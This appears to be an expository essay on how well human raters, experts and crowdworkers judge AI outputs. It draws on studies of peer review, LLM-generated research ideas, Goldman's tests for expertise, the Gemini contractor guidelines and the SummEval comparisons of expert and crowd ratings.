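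An experiment by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues comes closer to what raters of chatbots have to judge, since chatbots' answers are not random buzzwords. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), they gave people short descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they imagine another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions of each explanation added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobes. This addition explained nothing, because every mental process involves some part of the brain.

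Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. The table gives the average ratings from 81 people with no training in neuroscience.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The novices could tell good explanations from bad ones, but the irrelevant sentence cut the difference in their ratings from 1.59 points to 0.74. Students on an introductory neuroscience course were also susceptible, and no less so at the end of the term than at the start. A group of 48 experts was not susceptible, and even found good explanations less satisfying when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience.

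Other experiments have replicated the effect in people without expertise. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found it among college students, and adding pictures of brain scans made no further difference. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that people also preferred longer explanations, but length did not account for the appeal of neuroscience. They also had people choose between a good explanation and a bad one, much as Arena voters choose between answers. People usually chose the good explanation, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

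Some training thus did not protect the students, although the experts' greater knowledge apparently protected them. But psychologists already accepted the good explanations, so the experts only had to recognize a sound explanation in their own field, not decide whether an unfamiliar idea was right.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated ideas that might really be new. The study recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, to write one proposal each. The seven topics included making chatbots more factual and less biased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked the distinct ideas by comparing them in pairs. Another language model rewrote all the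 proposals in one style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell which ones people had written.

The 79 reviewers were also researchers in the field, and 72 of them had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. They spent about half an hour on each review. On a 10-point scale, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant in each of the study's analyses. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

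The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI proposals were also longer (1,186 words against 902), which may have impressed reviewers, just as length impresses voters.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. They evidently judged an idea by how interesting it would be if it worked.

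Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested newness more directly. They asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources. Of these documents, 36 came from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system, and the rest were examples published by other researchers. The experts found that 24% either matched the method of an earlier paper point by point or borrowed a large part of their method without credit. This figure counts only cases that an author of the earlier work confirmed. Including cases where no author could be reached raises it to 36%. The confirmed cases included two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples.

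Gupta and Pruthi's result shows that a novelty score depends on how hard the rater looks for earlier work. It doesn't show that AI ideas are less original than human ones, because they did not run the same search on proposals written by people. Si and colleagues' reviewers did some searching, since 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. But finding a paper that describes the same method in different words can take much longer than half an hour.

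In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas worked. Forty-three researchers each carried out one of the proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. A new group of 58 experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, reviewed the papers and code. The table compares the average scores of the same 43 ideas before and after they were carried out.

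| Score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The researchers assigned ideas at random within each person's preferred topics instead of choosing the highest-rated ones, so the drop isn't explained by selecting ideas that got high ratings by luck and would be expected to score lower later.

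The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When they had only the written idea, they often assumed the method would work and scored it accordingly. One reviewer wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Once reviewers had the results, they could see that some methods barely improved on simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing.

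The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't change what earlier papers contain. Similar work published in the meantime is probably not the cause, since it should have lowered the scores of human ideas too, and those barely changed. The second group of reviewers may have known the literature better, but it seems more likely that the first group rated some ideas as more novel because they found them exciting, which would be a halo effect.

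In the study by Si and colleagues, an idea's early scores also predicted its later ones poorly. The correlations ranged from −0.32, for the excitement of AI ideas, to 0.21, for the excitement of human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction can arise by chance, so early ratings may have modest predictive value that the study was too small to detect. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so their scores are weak evidence about the ideas today's models propose. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting which ideas would work may persist as models improve.

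Even an expert with good judgment will like many wrong ideas when right ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 new ideas will turn out to be right, and an expert likes 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The expert will like 8 right ideas and 36 wrong ones, so only 18% of the ideas they like will be right. If 50 of the 100 ideas were right, that figure would be 67%. A rater who does well on ordinary questions, where many answers are correct, may therefore do badly at identifying insights.

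### How well peer reviewers agree and predict

Peer review, in which researchers assess each other's work before publication, is the longest-running attempt to use expert judgment to recognize good new ideas. How much reviewers agree with each other limits how well any one of them can predict an idea's later success.

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other group's scores sorted those ideas the same way. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers agreed 66.0% of the time at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2021, and 71.9% of the time on language model papers at ICLR, another AI conference, in 2024. The conference reviewers were judging finished papers with results, which probably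 made their task easier.

NeurIPS has twice had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites the results: in 2014, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted, and in 2021 it rejected 50.6%. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's choices, rather than about half.

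Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers cited the papers. Scores and citations weren't correlated among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones.

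Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, found a similar weakness in expert judgment when they followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Manuscripts with better reviews tended to receive more citations. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the manuscripts that became the most cited, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

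Citations are an imperfect test of insight, because researchers also cite papers that are fashionable, convenient or wrong. A reviewer who predicts citations well may be predicting other experts' preferences rather than recognizing insight. But if reviewers' scores predict neither citations nor experimental results, it's hard to see what else would show that the reviewers had recognized an insight.

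### Editors who preferred AI reviews

Reviews of unpublished papers are a good place to look for insight, because a reviewer's job is to tell the author something they have missed. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by people. The 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to advise academics on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they received as high or very high quality.

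Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged all 134 pairs in both orders. It chose the AI review both times for 132 pairs and made no consistent choice for the other two. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that giving GPT-5.5 the full manuscripts as well did not change this result.

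Style doesn't seem to fully explain why the AI reviews won. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, they kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The rewriting is a stronger check than Arena's style control because it changes the style directly.

An audit also checked whether the reviews' claims were accurate. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the audit found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so the audit probably missed many false statements about other research.

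The editors were less able to judge importance because they had not read the manuscripts. They could tell whether a criticism sounded serious, but not whether it applied to the paper's main argument or whether the reviewer had missed a more serious problem. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports that other researchers suspect the editors were not specialists in the papers' subjects either. Erz also objects that a language model drew up the list of qualities on which the AI judge compared the reviews, although King and Worthington had experts check them. That objection doesn't apply to the editors' overall preferences.

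A review can be accurate and thorough and still miss the flaw that matters most. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested this by planting one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 published articles. Four current language models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. They also recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles, which had already passed peer review. An editor who saw only the reviews would probably not have noticed a missed flaw. People miss planted flaws too, but the experiment had no human reviewers for comparison.

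The authors are best placed to judge whether a comment was new, because they know what they had already considered. They rated the human reviews when they received them, but King and Worthington did not ask them to compare these with the AI reviews or track whether either kind of review led to a better paper. The result is good evidence that the AI reviews seemed more useful to experienced editors and contained fewer errors about the manuscripts. It is only weak evidence that the AI reviews contained more insight, which an editor could judge only with the manuscript and knowledge of its field.

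Earlier comparisons of whole reviews disagree. King and Worthington cite one from 2026 in which reviewers for *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 manuscripts. In another from the same year, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria. The two studies used different models, fields and human reviewers, so it's hard to say why their results differed.

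Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring insight by splitting reviews into separate criticisms. They recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and matched each scientist to papers in their own area. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and, if so, rated its significance. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The highest significance rating was for "an insightful concern" that would meaningfully improve the paper. The scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, or nearly ten minutes on each.

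OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met all three criteria in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often significant. The instructions also favoured the AI reviewers on this measure by limiting them to five criticisms, which let them keep to their strongest points. They averaged 4.2 criticisms, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. When full reviews were compared, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 48.6% of papers, according to a companion page from CMU (Carnegie Mellon University).

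Kim and colleagues also compared what the reviewers had noticed. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer of the same paper had raised. Any of these that were also correct and significant would count as insights, at least relative to what three expert readers had seen. But two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. An author might therefore learn something new from one AI review but much less from a second.

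Comparing reviews in pairs can't reveal this repetition. An editor who compares one AI review with one human review may prefer the AI's every time, even if the AI raises the same points about paper after paper. Taken together, the human reviews might still contain more new ideas.

### Expert judgment now or outcomes later

The best argument for relying on experts' overall judgment is that someone has to choose which ideas to try. Si and colleagues' participants spent an average of 103 hours trying each idea, enough time for about 200 of the half-hour reviews. Nobody can do that for thousands of ideas. Experts can also credit merits that a rubric didn't anticipate, and combine small signs of promise that they would struggle to list. The citation studies suggest that their judgment is useful for rejecting weak ideas.

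Outcomes can mislead too, since a good idea can fail when the person carrying it out makes a mistake. Waiting for outcomes also delays the benefits of good ideas. While specialists doubted the link between bacteria and ulcers, patients who could have taken antibiotics kept treating their symptoms with drugs that reduced stomach acid.

The argument for waiting until an idea has been tested is that experts seem to be weakest where insight matters most. They can say that an idea would be important if it were true, but often they can't tell whether it is. An experiment can settle that, and for a mathematical idea, a computer can sometimes check the proof. Neither shows whether the result is important or new, so experts still have to judge that, but they no longer have to guess whether the idea works.

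A developer who wants to use ratings of insight could therefore ask experts separately whether an idea is new, how important it would be if true, and how likely it is to be true. An expert could then report that an idea is exciting but doubtful, instead of averaging the two judgments into one score. The probabilities are forecasts that the developer can check later. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* uses expert evaluations of economics papers that already include such predictions as well as ratings.

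The check would have to include ideas that the experts disliked, preferably chosen at random. Testing only the highly rated ideas would show the developer how often experts are wrong about ideas they like, but not how many good ideas they reject, such as Marshall and Warren's.

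## Who counts as a qualified rater

Who counts as a qualified rater depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters apply the judgment of the model's designers to answers the designers have no time to judge themselves. In the evidence role, raters help the designers find out a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority role, raters represent the public, so the designers follow the raters' decision even if the designers would have decided differently.

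The table summarises the raters, checks and ways of combining votes that Coyne thinks suit each role, with the two kinds of evidence in separate rows.

| Role | Who qualifies | How to check the raters | How to combine their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels and with each other | One verdict per answer, treating dissent as noise |
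| Evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the subject | Compare them with each other | Usually one verdict per answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither comparison, since members of a community can differ | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither comparison | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

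Who counts as a qualified rater depends on what is being rated. If an answer recommends a dose of ibuprofen for a small child, five hundred adults chosen at random would be well qualified to say whether the answer is useful or its tone offensive. If 30% of them find the tone offensive, that percentage is the result to report, because a majority verdict of "not offensive" would hide it. But if 70% think the dose is safe, that percentage measures only what the adults believe. A pharmacist would be a much better judge of the dose, but would be a poor substitute for the 500 adults in judging the tone.

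Arena's self-selected voters don't fit any of the four rows well. Their votes are evidence about the preferences of people who use the site.

For factual questions, agreement among raters is a weaker check than the table suggests, because raters who all trust confident answers will agree with each other. A developer also needs gold items. Coyne associates these with extension, thinking of labels that the designers wrote, but a gold item can test factual judgment if its answer comes from outside the company.

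The difference matters when a rater knows more than the designers. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for choosing raters. This suits extension, where raters apply the designers' judgment on their behalf, but on medical questions it would count against a doctor who corrected the researchers' mistakes. The researchers also told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment.

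Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers decide for themselves that year what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not remove people for disagreeing. Coyne classes this as evidence. But the researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, which doesn't test whether they can recognise a wrong dose.

Coyne recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality from raters suited to judge it. Pharmacists would rate the accuracy of the dose, and parents would rate the clarity. Someone must still decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy. Coyne accepts this but replies that a single overall rating already contains a hidden weighting.

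### Six tests for factual questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a firm pink bump that has been growing on their shin for two months. The chatbot replies that the bump is probably not melanoma because it is round, has an even border and is all one colour, and suggests waiting six months. The chatbot checked for the usual warning signs, but some melanomas are pink, round and fast-growing, so the person should see a doctor soon. A developer asks a cardiologist with 25 years of experience to rate the answer.

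The cardiologist has a 99% approval score on an online platform, meaning that earlier clients accepted 99% of the cardiologist's work. Someone with that score is unlikely to be careless. But clients who don't know the right answer will reject only work that looks careless, so a rater can make plausible mistakes for years without losing approval. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments all had perfect approval records, and they still missed most of the factual errors in answers that sounded authoritative.

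A medical licence is better evidence, because examiners have tested the cardiologist on medicine, including some dermatology. But it shows only that the cardiologist met a minimum standard decades ago, and in this case partial knowledge does harm. A layperson might have no opinion about the bump, but the cardiologist remembers the warning signs from medical school, sees that the answer applies them correctly, and approves it.

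A degree in an unrelated subject is even weaker evidence that a rater is qualified. Graduates may tend to read carefully, as those in Wu and Aji's study seemed to, but the errors they penalised were obvious.

Years of practice help only with the kind of case that someone has practised on. A cardiologist with 25 years of experience has probably noticed hundreds of odd-looking spots on patients' skin but seldom heard what a biopsy found, so those years taught them very little dermatology. Requiring long experience keeps out beginners, but it can also favour people whose knowledge is out of date.

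A dermatologist should know about pink melanomas, so matching the specialty to the question solves the problem here. But specialties are broad, and some questions involve more than one. A dermatologist who has done only cosmetic work for years may not be much better than the cardiologist at recognising unusual cancers. If the question were about skin that had turned blue-grey, the cardiologist might be the first to suspect amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause this. The developer should match the person's experience to the question instead of relying on the name of the specialty.

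The person who wrote the question is qualified to judge whether the reply was useful to them, but not whether it was right, because they asked in order to find out. The exception is a specialist who tests a model with a question whose answer they already know, which is in effect a gold item.

Gold items test a rater's accuracy directly. Suppose a developer shows applicants 20 pairs of dermatology answers, one right and one wrong in each, and accepts anyone who picks the right answer at least 15 times. The table gives the chance of passing this test and a longer one with the same 75% pass mark.

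| Rater's true accuracy | Chance of passing: 15 of 20 | Chance of passing: 75 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 65% | 25% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% | 91% |

The short test keeps out nearly all the guessers, but it admits a quarter of the mediocre raters and rejects a fifth of the good ones. The longer test is much better, but at ten minutes a pair it takes nearly 17 hours. That would cost more than $2,000 per applicant at the $125 an hour that Yang and colleagues allowed for some of their lawyers.

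A good score also applies only to the kind of question tested. If the cardiologist got 95% on cardiology items, a developer who treated medicine as one subject would then trust them about the bump.

### How to recognise an expert without being one

Whoever writes the dermatology items must know dermatology. To find such a person, the developer has to know dermatology already or trust someone else who does. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides*, when he wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

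In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use: the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with each. A developer would be in this position if one dermatologist called the answer about the bump dangerous and another called it acceptable.

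The developer can't check the dermatologists' technical claims, but may notice that one of them rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a legitimate but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Speed and smoothness are much less reliable signs, because people can acquire them by practicing debate. The developer has particular reason to be wary of them, since such polish also leads raters to accept wrong answers from chatbots.

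Asking more dermatologists helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let H be the claim that the answer is dangerous. If dermatologist X believes H, the odds that H is true are multiplied by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

Suppose dermatologists call 80% of dangerous answers dangerous, and 20% of acceptable ones. X's opinion then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. When a second dermatologist, Y, agrees with X, the odds are multiplied again, this time by

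P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and examined the case separately, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by another factor of 4, for a total of 16. But suppose Y trained under X and follows X's opinion 90% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The second factor is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds, and neither would the agreement of a hundred colleagues like Y.

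Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. Choosing raters by their credentials therefore can't protect a developer from a mistake that a whole field shares. In the early 1980s, many of the specialists who doubted that bacteria could cause ulcers must have had excellent credentials.

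Outsiders can often discover interests more easily than errors. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Paid raters also have interests, and one who wants more work may hesitate to tell a client that its gold items are wrong.

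According to Goldman, track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can infer that the predictor has some special knowledge without understanding how the predictions are made.

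A developer who knows no dermatology could use this method to score dermatologists on skin cancer, given photographs of a hundred growths and the later biopsy results. The pathologists who read the biopsies are also experts, but they examine cells under a microscope instead of looking at the skin, so their errors should be largely independent of the dermatologists'. Interpreting a track record still takes some knowledge, because a dermatologist might be right about a hundred growths that any doctor could have identified, and the developer might not realise that they were easy.

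### When experience produces skill

If there is no track record, the developer can still ask whether an expert's work could have taught them the skill in question. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman was known for finding flaws in expert judgment and Klein for studying its successes, and they were surprised by how much they agreed.

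Some nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests detected it, although they couldn't at first explain how. By contrast, a long study of political experts found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein say this is because large historical events are too complex to predict, however much experience someone has.

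Misleading feedback can strengthen a bad judgment. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without washing hands between patients, and so infected them and made the predictions come true. A rater whose clients approve every plausible rating also gets quick and clear but misleading feedback.

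Kahneman and Klein also report a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed. Livestock judges, astronomers and accountants did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. If they are right, a developer should ask which specific judgments a rater has practised and had corrected, not just what the rater's profession is.

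Raters can't reliably tell whether they are qualified from how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right, and that people without expertise don't recognise when they lack knowledge. Professionals who get clear feedback and face consequences for their errors, such as weather forecasters and engineers, seem better at recognising their limits.

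These conditions apply mainly to immediate judgments. A cardiologist who spent half an hour reading about melanoma could find the error in the answer about the bump without a trained intuition for skin conditions. But the answer agreed with what they remembered, so they had little reason to look.

### An index that needs no answer key

Shanteau later worked with David Weiss and other colleagues on a way to measure expertise without knowing the right answers. They reasoned that an expert should give different scores to things that differ and similar scores to the same thing on different occasions. Their index is

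index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between a rater's average scores for different answers, multiplied by the number of times the rater scores each one. Inconsistency is the average variance between the rater's repeated scores for the same answer. A developer can calculate both by giving the rater some answers twice without pointing out the repeats.

Suppose three people each score three dermatology answers twice, on a scale from 1 to 10. The third person knows no medicine and scores longer answers higher, and the wrong answer is the longest.

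| Rater | Correct answer | Partly correct answer | Wrong answer | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 9, 7 | 6, 4 | 3, 1 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Cardiologist | 7, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater who favours length | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

The dermatologist's average scores are 8, 5 and 2. Their variance is 9, and doubling it gives a discrimination of 18. Each pair of repeated scores differs by 2 points, so the variance within each pair is 2, and the index is 18 divided by 2, or 9. The cardiologist's averages are only a point apart, and the index is 1, which means that the differences between answers are no larger than the cardiologist's inconsistency would produce by chance.

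The rater who favours length gets the same index as the dermatologist but puts the answers in exactly the wrong order. The index measures one person's reliability, and it has the same limitation as measures of agreement between people. A low score is a good reason to doubt a rater, but a high score may come from applying a bad rule consistently. The developer still needs biopsies, or something like them, to tell these two raters apart.

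### The Gemini contractors

Developers sometimes use raters who say they are unqualified. In December 2024, Google stopped letting contractors who rated answers from its chatbot Gemini skip questions far outside their expertise. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Before the change, someone with no scientific background could skip a specialised question about cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*.

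The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on documents seen by TechCrunch, reports that contractors had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a question if much of the information was missing or if it involved harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to make ratings more accurate by passing questions to better-qualified people.

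Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

This defence is partly reasonable, since a person with no scientific background can judge whether an answer about cardiology is well organised, and Coyne also recommends having different raters judge different qualities. But people often can't tell which parts they understand. The cardiologist understood every word of the answer about the pink bump and had no reason to add a note. The old rule had the same weakness, because people skip only the questions they know are beyond them, but it let those questions go to someone else.

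The notes could make up for this if Google excluded the accuracy ratings that came with them and sent those answers to specialists. Simply combining all the ratings would leave any shared mistakes in place. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, its new test of factual accuracy, but that test checks answers against material supplied with the question, so it doesn't help when someone asks about a bump without supplying any.

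### What research papers report about raters

Researchers who publish human ratings usually give some description of the raters, but often not enough to judge whether they were qualified. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 natural language processing papers from 2018 to 2025, covering 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote text. They used a language model to extract the details, after it matched checked human labels about as well as individual human coders matched each other.

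| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited people | 90.4% |
| Level of expertise | 86.5% |
| Instructions, in enough detail to repeat the task | 34.1% |
| Proficiency in the language of the task | 24.0% |
| Training for the task | 18.7% |

The 86.5% figure for expertise may be misleading. The coding scheme has a category for tasks that need no special knowledge, so the figure may include papers that didn't describe anyone's expertise. Two people coding the same task agreed on the level of expertise only 52.1% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.353). Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute such disagreements mainly to incomplete or ambiguous descriptions in the papers.

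The scheme also told the language model to record raters' education as reported if a paper described them as experts, on the grounds that the researchers must have checked it. A paper could therefore get credit for reporting education by calling the cardiologist a medical expert, even if it didn't mention that the questions were about skin.

Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that used them to build datasets, particularly about recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Reporting improved over the whole period, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that covers these details. They chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, so reporting in the rest of the field may be worse.

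When a paper describes its raters poorly, readers can't tell a test by dermatologists from a test by doctors in general, even if the raters were qualified. Coyne warns of a related problem, in which a company publicly credits independent experts or the public for decisions that its own designers largely controlled. The company may then appear less responsible for harmful answers than it is.

### The market for specialist raters

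Companies that recruit raters often start with credentials that are easy to search for. In 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported that recruiters for work on Gemini messaged people whose LinkedIn profiles mentioned writing, editing or a PhD in the humanities. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Nation* that a recruiter looking for teachers contacted Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade. In May 2023, he became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters" for Google's AI products.

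Super raters had to have a master's degree or a PhD, and were typically writers, teachers and people from creative fields, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. A former teacher may be an excellent judge of whether a ten-year-old would understand an explanation, but for a question about melanoma, this degree requirement is an even weaker test than the cardiologist's licence.

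The market has continued to grow. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Uber now offers white-collar gig work such as AI training. Four current and former workers said the work paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held. Higher pay should attract more specialists, but it also gives others a stronger reason to exaggerate their qualifications.

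How easily a company can check those qualifications depends on the field. American state medical boards publish lists of licensed doctors, and certifying bodies let anyone look up a doctor's specialty, so a company can confirm in a few minutes that an applicant is a dermatologist. Universities can confirm degrees, usually with the applicant's permission. But there is no register of people who are good at judging historical arguments or experimental design, so a company may have to rely on a CV, a work sample or an interview by someone who knows the subject.

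Checking a credential at recruitment also doesn't show who does the work afterwards. A dermatologist could hand the account to someone else, or paste each question into a chatbot and copy its answer. Adding new gold items throughout the job would help catch a substitute rater. It would be less effective against chatbot use, because a chatbot may do well on questions with settled answers and still share the mistakes of the model under test.

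## What rater expertise changes in the results

Specialists cost more than crowdworkers and are harder to find, so a developer needs to know whether hiring them would change the results. Suppose a dermatologist scores three answers about the pink bump 6, 4 and 2 out of 10, and a crowdworker scores them 9, 7 and 5. The crowdworker's scores are higher, but the order is the same, so a developer who only needed a ranking would gain nothing by hiring the dermatologist. If the crowdworker had given 9, 5 and 7 instead, the last two answers would have switched places but the winner would be the same. That switch would matter little to someone choosing one model to release, but any change in the order affects a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons.

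Giving experts and generalists the same answers and instructions would test how expertise affects ratings, but few researchers have done exactly that. In several of the best-known comparisons, the two groups also worked in different ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results came from expertise.

### Two panels and the same 1,600 summaries

SummEval, a public dataset from 2021, comes close to an ideal test of how expertise changes ratings. Sixteen computer programs each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers then scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. The crowdworkers' scores were reliable but almost unrelated to the experts'.

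Narayanan checked the same LLM judge, a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, against both panels. The table gives the correlations between the sets of scores.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
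| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same scores from this judge would seem fairly good to a researcher who checked them against the experts and useless to one who checked them against the crowd. A better judge would not have agreed more with the crowd. Narayanan tried six sizes of the model, and the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the average correlation with the crowd never rose above about 0.05.

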